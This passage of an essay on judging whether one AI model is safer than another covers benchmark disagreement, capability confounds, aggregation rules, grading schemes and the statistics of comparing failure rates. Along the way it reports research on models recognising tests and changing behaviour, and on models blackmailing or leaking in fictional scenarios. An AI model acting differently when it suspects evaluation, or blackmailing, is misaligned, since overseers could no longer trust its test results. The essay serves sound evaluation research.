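A different one of the 18 models scores best on each benchmark, and the table lists these three models first. This result is better supported than Li and Fung's comparison of 12 newer models. InjecAgent scores range from 0.31 to 0.94 here, so there is no floor effect. When the researchers split each benchmark's items in half at random, the models ranked almost identically on both halves, with corrected correlations of at least 0.96, so the choice of items can't explain the disagreement between benchmarks. The researchers ran each model only once, so they did not measure variation between runs. AgentDojo, whose scores may be reversed in the earlier study, covered only five models and does not contribute to this result.

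Wang's team expected the rankings to differ, because judging a record and resisting an attack are different skills. They conclude only that a developer can't use one of these scores in place of another to rank models.

Across 18 models, the rank correlation between how many safe records a model passed on R-Judge and how well it did on AgentHarm was +0.02. An earlier analysis of seven models had found a correlation of -0.64, which suggested a trade-off. This was plausible, since a suspicious model might both refuse more harmful tasks and raise more false alarms. But a correlation across seven models has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The +0.02 is also uncertain, since leaving out one developer's models at a time moves it anywhere from -0.22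 to +0.39.

The researchers call all their analyses exploratory, although they wrote down hypotheses and rules before each round of data collection. Nobody outside the team can verify when they wrote those notes, and they planned later rounds after seeing earlier results. In July 2026, for example, they added some models, saw a correlation weaken, and wrote a new prediction before testing up to 17 more. The new estimate fell within the range they had predicted, but the pooled data included the models that had suggested the prediction. The uncertainty interval also included a value they had predicted it would exclude.

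### Scores that rise with general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) is the usual reference for the second problem. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

To measure how common the problem is, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as exam questions and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that differs most across the models. That sum captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then computed the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher is safer.

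| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | -0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | -0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | -0.88 |

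For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores followed capability at least as closely as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues put around half of safety benchmarks in this group. Accuracy on the BBQ bias test tracks reasoning, but its correlation with capability was 0.77 for the questions with enough information to answer and -0.37 for the ambiguous ones.

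Sometimes the formula is at fault and a better one is available. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, and lower is better. If a model is right with probability p whenever it states a confidence of c, its expected score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

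Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.24. Lower scores are better, but both models are perfectly calibrated, and the first scores better only because it is more accurate. In Ren's data, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure based on the first part alone correlated with accuracy at 0.20.

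How much this matters depends on the claim. If a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users are better off whatever the cause, and "A gives fewer false answers than B" can be true. But this doesn't show that the developer's safety work produced the improvement, or that A is safer than another equally capable model. The problem is worse for ETHICS, because a model can correctly label an act as wrong and still carry it out. Ren et al. recommend that developers avoid claiming improved safety unless safety has improved by more than capability gains would explain. That seems right for claims about safety research, but too strict for a buyer choosing between two finished models.

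### What is left after adjusting for capability

Wang's team tested the same concern on agent benchmarks, using two sets of exam questions, MMLU and GPQA, to measure capability. The choice of score made a large difference on R-Judge, where the correlation with MMLU was +0.76 for F1 but only +0.16 for the share of safe records passed.

They then tested whether each safety score was related to three other outcomes after controlling for capability: success at customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks. In outline, they predicted every model's rank on the safety test from its capability rank, did the same for each outcome, and correlated the two sets of prediction errors.

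| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | -0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (safe records passed), adjusted | -0.09 | +0.37 | -0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | -0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only AgentHarm's adjusted correlation, +0.72, is clearly different from zero. When the researchers resampled whole developers, the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that AgentHarm measures compliance and not just exam knowledge, but it provides little evidence about safety in general. The other adjusted correlations don't rule out a relationship, because a study of this size would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

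The -0.44 in the first row suggests that more capable models blackmailed and leaked more often. It shrank to -0.16 when the panel grew to 40 models, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Models with similar exam scores also behaved very differently. For example, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. But exam scores don't cover planning or tool use, so some of that gap could be a difference in ability.

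### Declining to do harm and being unable to

A low rate of completed harm can mean that a model refuses harmful tasks or that it tries them and fails. AgentHarm's score is based on how much of each harmful task the agent completes. The software records refusals separately and doesn't use them to calculate the score. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but got only 30% on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25%. Failed attempts may therefore account for much of its 0.89 AgentHarm score.

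For example, suppose testers give models A and B harmful tasks to carry out as agents, and A agrees to 2% of them and B to 6%. If A completes every task it accepts and B completes a quarter of those it accepts, the rates of completed harm are 2% for A and 1.5% for B. B looks safer by this measure, although it agrees to do harm three times as often. If B's developer improves B's tool use and changes nothing else, its rate of completed harm could rise to 6%.

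InjecAgent has a similar problem with outputs that its scoring program can't read. Llama 3.1 8B produced readable output in only 116 of 300 cases. It resisted the attack in 32% of those, compared with 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost always produced readable output. If unreadable outputs count as safe, Llama's score rises to 73.7%, above Gemini's 71.3%.

Low ability can also make a model look less safe than it is. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, gave four small open models further training on ordinary tasks, then sent them 1,840 harmful prompts. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B's measured rate of harmful responses rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. But models trained on these questions had begun to answer everything as if it were multiple choice, often with a single letter,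 and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The researchers recommend always measuring the perplexity of the responses too, to help interpret the safety score. Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts a text, and is high for garbled text.

Since these errors can go in either direction, no standard correction will remove them. Testers need to record whether the model refused, tried and failed, or produced nonsense. They can also test a version that never refuses, if they have access to one.

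Inability prevents harm just as well as refusal does when the claim is about how much harm a particular version does in a particular system. The same is true for claims about dangerous knowledge. Ren's correlations of -0.81 to -0.88 on the three WMDP tests mean that weaker models know less that would help someone build a weapon. For open-weight models, inability is the better protection, because refusals are easy to remove but supplying missing knowledge takes expertise.

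The reply fails if the claim is that a model has better safeguards or is less willing to do harm. It also fails if the claim extends to the model's successor, or to the same model with better tools. And it doesn't cover accidents, which inability often causes. An agent that deletes the wrong folder through incompetence does damage, and more capable models are less likely to make such mistakes.

### How often models recognise a test

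Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the transcript came from a benchmark, and averaged the answers into a score. The paper reports an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

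The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families, the newest model always scored highest, so a new model and its predecessor are likely to differ in recognition. Small gaps are less reliable because the choice of questions can change a score by up to 0.08, and the ranking can change depending on which model wrote the real-use transcripts.

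This test measures what models can recognise when asked, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes controlling a robot, models suspected a test without being asked in 14% of the hazardous episodes for which their reasoning was available, and in 10% of the harmless ones. The rate for hazardous episodes varied from 4% to 22% between settings.

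A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models, and for every model the classifiers separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. The models' written responses showed any sign of awareness in at most 6.1% of cases. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the internal signal and the written signs was below 0.19. The written rate also depends on the scoring scale. When the researchers had the same kind of judge score the Olmo models' responses from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 3, the share scoring above zero rose from 3–6% to 57–67%.

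### Whether recognition changes what they do

A model's recognition that it is being tested affects its safety score only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. Heidari and colleagues describe experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing statements about being in a test had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about evaluation made models less likely to take covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two contexts.

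These results can all be true of the models tested. They suggest that some models show large effects and others don't, which is the worst case for comparing two models because a tester can't assume that both respond alike.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal signal that it is being evaluated changed how often it complied with harmful requests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but steering can affect several things at once, so some of the change might come from a direct effect on refusal.

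Recognizing a test can make a model behave worse rather than better. The model may take a harmful action because it has worked out that the setting is simulated and nobody will get hurt. Its score would then understate how safely it behaves in real use.

### Why an identical test can still favour one model

Suppose a model fails at a rate f on harmful requests it takes to be real and at a rate g on those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share w of the test items, and the items are otherwise alike, the measured failure rate is

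(1 − w) × f + w × g

The test understates the real rate by w × (f − g). When two models are compared, this error cancels only if w × (f − g) is the same for both, and giving them the same items does not ensure that.

Suppose A's 2% and B's 6% are their rates in real use. If A never recognises a test, while B recognises 80% of the items as tests and refuses them all, A's measured rate is still 2% but B's is 1.2%, so the test wrongly ranks B as safer. If both models recognise half the items and refuse them, the measured rates are 1% and 3%. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from four percentage points to two.

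Dropping every item on which a model mentions a test doesn't reliably remove the effect of test recognition from its safety score, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The remaining items may also differ from the ones removed, since the most obvious tests are often the most blatant requests, which models tend to refuse anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards doesn't show whether it had recognised the test while it was responding.

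Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting recognition scores next to safety results. That would warn readers about a possible bias but wouldn't measure it, because a recognition score contains w and not f − g. A better check is to give each model the same requests in two versions, one that looks like a benchmark and one that resembles ordinary use, and see how much each model's failure rate changes. If A's rate stays at 2% and B's rises from 1.2% on the first version to 5% on the second, the benchmark made B look safer than it is. With open-weight models, testers can also steer the model towards treating the test as real use. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to add a harmless marker to its code only during tests, and this steering made it add the marker less often.

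Neither check is certain to work, because a model might recognise the realistic version too. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

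## Turning several measures into one verdict

Even if the figures for models A and B are accurate, A may do better on some measures and B on others. Calling either one safer overall then requires a rule for combining the results. Four common rules are dominance, a weighted sum, minimum standards and a single primary measure.

### Dominance

One model dominates another if it is at least as safe on every chosen measure and safer on at least one. The rule uses no weights, so people who disagree about which harms matter most can all accept its verdict. It gives no verdict on A and B, because A complies with fewer harmful requests and resists planted instructions better but has 10 severe failures per 1,000 harmful requests, while B has 2.

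Dominance produces a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Among the four models in the earlier table from Wang and colleagues, o3-mini and GPT-4.1-nano each beat Mistral Large on all three benchmarks, but dominance does not rank the other four pairs.

If a verdict requires one model to lead on every measure, verdicts become rarer as testers add measures. If a coin toss decided which of two models led on each measure, one model would lead on all of them 12.5% of the time with four measures and about 0.2% with ten. Real measures often agree more than coin tosses do, but improving a model on one measure can also make it worse on another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent studies in which training aimed at one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

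Adding a measure can remove a dominance verdict but never reverse it, so the rule is harder to abuse by adding measures than by leaving them out. If A's developer drops severe failures and refusals of harmless requests from the list, A dominates B.

### Severity weights

A weighted sum multiplies each result by a number that reflects its importance and adds up the products. In the simplest case, a severe failure counts w times as much as a mild one. Per 1,000 harmful requests, A scores 10w + 10 and B scores 2w + 58, and the model with the lower score is judged safer. The scores are equal at w = 6, so A is judged safer if w is below 6 and B if w is above 6.

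| Weight of a severe failure | A | B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | A |
| 5 | 60 | 68 | A |
| 6 | 70 | 70 | tie |
| 10 | 110 | 78 | B |
| 100 | 1,010 | 258 | B |

Model A comes out safer if testers score a mild failure as 1 and a severe one as 5, but model B does if they score a severe one as 10. Either scale would look normal in a technical report, so a developer who has already seen the failure counts can pick the one that favours its model and truthfully call it common.

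A model wins a weighted sum under every set of positive weights only if it dominates, meaning it does at least as well as the other on every measure and better on at least one. If neither model dominates, each is ahead on something, and putting nearly all the weight there makes it the winner. A total is therefore very weak evidence if somebody chose the weights after seeing the results, because the same data could have supported the opposite verdict.

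A weight can still be justified. If a severe failure is a fraud that costs its victim $10,000 and a mild one costs somebody $100, w is 100 and B is clearly safer. People often don't need to agree on the exact weight, since everyone who puts w above 6 will choose B. Testers can help by publishing the value of w at which the verdict changes, so that readers can apply their own judgment. That value is an estimate. If a second batch of 1,000 requests produced 4 severe and 56 mild failures from B, and the same results as before from A, it would rise from 6 to about 7.7.

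### Minimum standards and primary measures

A buyer can also set a limit on each measure, discard any model that exceeds one, and compare the rest on a single measure. Suppose the limits are 5% for planted instructions, 15% for refusals of harmless requests and 5 severe failures per 1,000 harmful requests, and the buyer compares the remaining models on compliance. A exceeds the limit on severe failures, so B wins. If the buyer raises that limit to 10, both models pass and A wins by 2% to 6%.

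With this rule, a model can't make up for severe failures by having very few mild ones. The drawback is that one more failure in 1,000 can disqualify a model that is close to a limit. The rule can also disqualify every model. With limits of 5 severe failures and 3% for planted instructions, neither A nor B passes, and a regulator may care more about that than about which of them is safer.

The simplest rule is to name one primary measure, base the verdict on it, and report the others beside it. The verdict then depends on which measure is chosen, since A wins on compliance and B wins on severe failures. That choice is the only judgment involved, and anyone can see and dispute it. But someone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can pick the winner, just as they could by choosing the weights, and readers may not read as far as the other measures.

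### Arrow's theorem

Each of these rules either gives no verdict or requires a choice that determines the verdict. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits what a cleverer rule could do. Arrow studied voters who rank options, but measures that rank models have the same structure.

Suppose there are at least two measures and three models, and the rule knows only how each measure ranks the models. One might want it to meet five conditions:

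- It works for every possible combination of rankings (universal domain).
- It ranks every pair of models, allowing ties, and never goes in a circle (completeness and transitivity).
- If every measure puts A ahead of B, so does the overall ranking (the Pareto condition).
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the measures rank those two, and not on any third model (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
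- No single measure settles the overall order whatever the others show (no dictator).

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five.

Majority rule, for example, can go in a circle. Take a third invented model, C:

| | Compliance | Severe failures per 1,000 | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10 | 1% |
| B | 6% | 2 | 4% |
| C | 8% | 5 | 0.5% |

A beats B on compliance and planted instructions. B beats C on compliance and severe failures. C beats A on severe failures and planted instructions. Each model is safer than one of the others on two of the three measures, so no model is the safest.

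Adding up ranks never produces a circle, but it breaks the independence condition. With only A and B in the test, their rank sums on these measures are 4 and 5, so A leads. Suppose the test also includes two poor models, D and E, which each comply with 10% of harmful requests and follow 8% of planted instructions, and have 4 and 6 severe failures respectively. A drops from second to fourth on severe failures, which raises its sum to 6, while B's stays at 5. B now leads, although A's and B's results haven't changed and B dominates both D and E.

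The four rules escape the theorem in different ways. Dominance gives up completeness, so it leaves some pairs of models unranked. A primary measure is a dictator in Arrow's sense, which is alarming in an election but can be sensible in a safety test. Weighted sums and minimum standards use the sizes of the results as well as their order, so the theorem doesn't cover them. List (2002), in *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, extends the theorem to groups in which each person ranks options on several dimensions, as a panel of safety experts might. In such groups, there is a danger that one dimension will decide everything, as well as the danger that one person will.

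Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when only two models are compared. List and Pettit's *Aggregating sets of judgments* describes a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May, which shows that majority voting is the only procedure that satisfies a few attractive conditions when there are two options. One condition is that every vote has equal weight. This is fair when citizens vote but hard to defend when the votes are safety measures, because mild failures then count as much as severe ones.

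### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Benchmarks that combine several tests have the same problem. According to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to analyse them and identified a trade-off between diversity and stability. A benchmark is diverse if its tests rank models differently, and stable if its overall ranking doesn't change for irrelevant reasons.

Adding D and E could reverse the order of A and B only because the measures disagreed. If all three measures had put A ahead of B, A's rank sum would have stayed lower no matter which models joined the test. A benchmark designer can get a stable ranking by using tests that agree, but then the extra tests add little information. Safety benchmarks often disagree, as the earlier comparisons showed, so a safety ranking built from ranks is especially likely to depend on which other models were tested.

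*Beyond Arrow* considers whether the rankings follow patterns that rule out the worst cases. One such pattern, single-peakedness, implies that among any three models, at least one never ranks last of the three on any measure. A majority vote over an odd number of measures then can't produce a cycle. A, B and C don't fit this pattern because each comes last once. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) instead offers several voting procedures and has users explicitly choose among them according to their preferences.

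### Whether the theorem applies to "safer"

*Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) studies words such as "healthy" and "democratic". Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on how they compare on heart health, joint health, freedom from disease and so on. An overall comparison requires a function that combines the orderings on these dimensions into one. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that this is the same problem as combining voters' preferences, and argue that the results of voting theory carry over. "Safer" fits their definition of a multidimensional comparative, so Arrow's theorem would apply to it too.

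Failure rates don't fit Arrow's premise that each dimension supplies only an ordering. If A complies with 2% of harmful requests and B with 6%, the measure shows how far apart they are as well as which is ahead. If the sizes of differences can also be compared between measures, a weighted sum meets all of Arrow's other conditions: it ranks every pair of models without cycles, follows the measures when they all agree, compares two models without regard to any third, and doesn't let a single measure decide every ranking. Each set of weights gives an acceptable rule, so there are infinitely many.

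Comparing sizes between measures is the harder part, because it takes a value judgment such as the choice of w. Multiplying the counts of severe and mild failures instead of adding them doesn't avoid that judgment, because the weights become exponents. With equal exponents, A scores 10 × 10 = 100 and B scores 2 × 58 = 116, so A is slightly safer. If the severe count is raised to the power of 1.1, the scores are about 126 and 124, so B is safer. Multiplication does make the choice of units irrelevant, since counting failures per 100,000 requests would multiply both scores by the same amount, but it also gives a perfect score of 0 to any model with no severe failures, however many mild ones it has.

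Some safety measures are little more than rankings. When a judge model rates harmfulness from 0 to 10, nobody knows whether an 8 is twice as bad as a 4. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) consider concepts whose dimensions have different kinds of scale, which leads to a separate impossibility result. They argue that this result depends on too restrictive a view of measurement, and that a more flexible view permits many ways of combining such dimensions.

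The difficulty is usually that too many rules are acceptable. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reach a similar conclusion about multidimensional comparatives in general, such as "healthier than", which they think are often vague. They imagine a series of possible versions of a person, Suzy, each with slightly worse joints than Bill and a slightly healthier heart than the version before. The first is clearly less healthy than Bill and the last is clearly healthier, but there is no obvious point at which the answer changes.

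The same can be done with A by reducing its severe failures and leaving everything else unchanged.

| A's severe failures per 1,000 | A is safer than B if w is |
|---|---|
| 10 | below 6 |
| 6 | below 12 |
| 4 | below 24 |
| 3 | below 48 |
| 2 | any positive number |

If reasonable people put w anywhere from 3 to 30, they all agree that the version with 3 severe failures is safer than B, even though it doesn't dominate B. They disagree about the versions with 4, 6 and 10. A useful compromise between requiring dominance and choosing a single weight is to call one model safer only if it is safer under every reasonable weight.

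Some philosophers would say that neither model is at least as safe as the other in the disputed cases. D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to say that one is, but that it is indeterminate which. The difference hardly matters to a developer who wants to advertise A as safer, since the unqualified claim isn't clearly true on either view.

### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, a non-profit association, publishes AILuminate, a family of chatbot benchmarks. Its working group includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies whose models the benchmarks would grade. The safety benchmark is at version 1.0, and a jailbreak benchmark is in draft at version 0.5. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that the designers wanted a single overall grade to help people without technical training decide whether to release, buy or permit a system.

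Testers send the system 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard. A group of judge models marks each response as violating the policy or not. The score S is the percentage of violations, and the grade depends mostly on the ratio

S* = S / S_ref

where S_ref is the score of a reference system. To find it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores.

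| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | violations in at most 0.1% of responses |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate |

This fixes the prompts, the judges and the grade boundaries in advance, so no developer can choose weights to suit its own results. The result still depends on weights, which are equal here because every violation counts once and every hazard has the same number of prompts. Medical advice without a disclaimer therefore counts as much as help with a chemical weapon. For A and B, this means w is 1 and A wins. Separate grades for each hazard partly make up for this, and *AILuminate* lists a graded scale of violations as a possible improvement.

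The grade also depends on the reference. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* puts the grade boundaries at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. If A and B scored 2% and 6%, both would be Very Good. If the reference were 3% instead, A would be Good and B Fair. MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time, so a model could drop a grade without changing. A comparison between two models should therefore use their percentages from the same edition of the benchmark, with the grades as a rough guide.

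MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems from 2024, eight of them graded Good. Two systems with that grade can differ almost threefold in violation rate. Mistral Large was graded Fair by itself and Good with an output filter, so the grade applies to the whole system, not just the model. Errors by the judges are the largest known source of uncertainty, and the error band around a score can cover more than one grade.

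A buyer still has to decide which grade is good enough and whether the benchmark covers the right things. Needless refusals don't affect the grade. The safety benchmark uses single prompts, so it doesn't test whether an agent follows planted instructions. Its simulated users are naive or moderately knowledgeable. On the jailbreak benchmark, 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade than on ordinary prompts, and five fell from Good to Poor. MLCommons withheld the names of those systems, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

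### A grade for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine companies. Its July edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

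The index fixes the indicators, the evidence, the grading scale and the equal weighting of domains, but deliberately lets each expert decide how to weight the indicators within a domain. An expert in whistleblowing, for example, can give little weight to a well-written policy if the company punishes dissent. But each expert's grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between two companies' grades comes from the experts' weights. The institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency.

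Weighting the domains equally is also a strong assumption. Meta came fourth overall, well ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But in current harms, the domain that includes safety benchmarks and incidents, Meta got a D- and the other two got a C-. Its higher overall rank came from the other domains, which mostly concern what companies test, promise and disclose. For example, one information-sharing indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

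Converting scores to letters has odd effects here as well. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades equal Z.ai's in five domains and beat it in governance, so on the letters Alibaba dominates. Yet Z.ai has the higher overall score, by 0.88 to 0.87, because the letters hide differences within each domain. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, only 0.02 below the value of a C+. (One passage of the index still calls it a C+.)

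This makes the index a poor basis for saying that one company's model is safer than another's, though not a bad tool for its purpose, which the Future of Life Institute describes as creating reputational pressure on companies to improve. Even the current-harms domain covers military contracts, watermarks and privacy along with benchmark results. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (the trade publication eWEEK, 2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

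### Whether to give one verdict at all

Buyers and regulators have good practical reasons to want a single verdict, since a company has to choose one model and a regulator has to allow a product or not. If nobody publishes an overall grade, people will still combine the measures, probably in their heads and with less information than the testers had. The Cloud Security Alliance says security teams described approval bottlenecks, waiting engineers and risk decisions that amounted to guesswork. In response, it offers RiskRubric.ai, which grades each model from A to F based on six areas. The alliance is promoting its own product, but the problem it describes is believable. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance Program* (2026) similarly proposes a "risk label" that non-specialists could use when buying AI systems.

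The argument against a single grade is that it hides trade-offs from the people who most need to know about them. Buyers face different risks, so no one set of weights suits them all. A grade can also make small differences look important. One of the institute's experts objected to companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives", which the index links to a concern that the differences are marginal for the largest risks. And a reassuring grade can be wrong. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of AILuminate's predecessor found problems that could give people a false sense of safety.

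I think the practical case supports something narrower than a universal ranking. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model needs minimum standards, which two models can both pass or both fail, rather than a comparison with a rival. A company choosing between models does need a ranking, but only for its own use, and it can apply its own weights if the testers publish the separate results. For buyers without the time or knowledge to do this, a label based on a fixed rule is probably better than guesswork. Even on a short label, testers could show how the verdict depends on the weight given to severe failures. For A and B, they could write that A has fewer failures, that B has fewer severe ones, and that B is safer for anyone who counts a severe failure as more than six mild ones.

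## How large a difference has to be

The verdicts on A and B so far are based on their raw failure counts. Another 1,000 harmful requests would give somewhat different counts, so testers need a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to attribute to chance. Before they see the results, they also need to choose a margin, m, below which a gap is too small to matter.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

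Let d be A's true failure rate minus B's. A developer who says A is safer is claiming superiority, which means d < 0. Non-inferiority is the weaker claim that A's failure rate exceeds B's by less than a margin m, or d < m. Equivalence means the two rates differ by less than m, or −m < d < m.

The test for each claim uses a confidence interval for d. If testers send n independent requests to each model, the interval is roughly

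observed difference ± z × √([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n)

where p_A and p_B are the observed failure rates, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.645 for a 90% one. To show superiority at the 5% significance level, the whole 95% interval has to lie below zero. To show equivalence, the whole 90% interval has to lie between −m and m. Statisticians call this TOST, for "two one-sided tests", because it amounts to testing each limit separately at the 5% level. Non-inferiority needs only the upper end of the 90% interval to lie below m. (A stricter version uses the 95% interval.)

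With a margin of two percentage points, five invented results would come out like this:

| Requests per model | Failure rates of the two models | 95% interval (points) | 90% interval (points) | Strongest claim for the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% and 6% | -5.7 to -2.3 | -5.4 to -2.6 | safer |
| 100 | 2% and 6% | -9.4 to 1.4 | -8.5 to 0.5 | at most 2 points worse |
| 100 | 5% and 5% | -6.0 to 6.0 | -5.1 to 5.1 | none |
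| 2,000 | 5% and 5% | -1.4 to 1.4 | -1.1 to 1.1 | equivalent |
| 10,000 | 2% and 2.5% | -0.9 to -0.1 | -0.8 to -0.2 | safer, but by less than the margin |

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally safe, because a small test will usually miss a real difference. If two models each fail 5 of 100 requests, either one could still be five points worse than the other. Treating "no significant difference" as equality also rewards developers for testing less. An equivalence test removes that incentive, because a smaller test gives a wider interval, which is less likely to fit inside the margin.

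With 10,000 requests per model, even a half-point difference is statistically significant. The developer could truthfully call its model "significantly safer", although everyone had agreed beforehand that a gap this small doesn't matter.

Choosing the margin requires judgment, because statistics can't determine it. A difference of two percentage points may be negligible on an exam where models score 70%, but a model that fails on 2% of harmful requests could double its failure rate and stay within that margin. It helps to convert the margin into harm. If a model receives 4 million harmful requests a year, as A did in an earlier example, each percentage point means 40,000 extra failures a year. For severe failures, a sensible margin would be a small fraction of a point.

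### How many requests a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. For 80% power at 5% significance, the number of independent requests per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

| True failure rates | Requests needed per model |
|---|---|
| 2% and 6% | about 370 |
| 0.2% and 1% | about 1,460 |
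| 50% and 54% | about 2,400 |
| 2% and 3% | about 3,800 |
| 2% and 2.5% | about 13,800 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it. The second row has the severe-failure rates of B and A, so a test large enough to show reliably which model fails less often may still be too small to show which has the lower rate of severe failures. With 50 requests per model, as in several of the agent tests described earlier, testers would have less than a one in five chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 6%.

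Tests of non-inferiority and equivalence can take just as many requests. If two models both fail on 2% of requests and the margin is one percentage point, showing that one is non-inferior takes about 2,400 requests per model for 80% power. Showing equivalence takes about 3,400, because the test has to rule out a difference as large as the margin in either direction.

Even a model with no failures in 50 trials could have a true failure rate of about 6% to 7%, which is as high as B's. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for n = 50 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 5.8% for p. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at that end, which raises the limit to 7.1%. Bringing the one-sided limit below 0.1% takes almost 3,000 trials without a failure.

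Official guidance has started to include this kind of planning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' evaluation bodies, recommends that evaluators balance the number of items and trials against their budget and run a power analysis when choosing a benchmark. It also advises scoring every model by the same criteria, but allows different prompts where the aim is to find each model's best performance. However, it mainly covers capability tests and leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of safeguards, propensities and agents, which are most of what a safety comparison needs. The formulas still apply to safety tests, because a failure rate is an average of zeros and ones just as accuracy is, but the margins used for capability tests don't carry over.

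### Giving both models the same requests

Testers can often learn more from each request by sending it to both models. If each model gets a separate sample, one may by chance get more requests that are hard to refuse.

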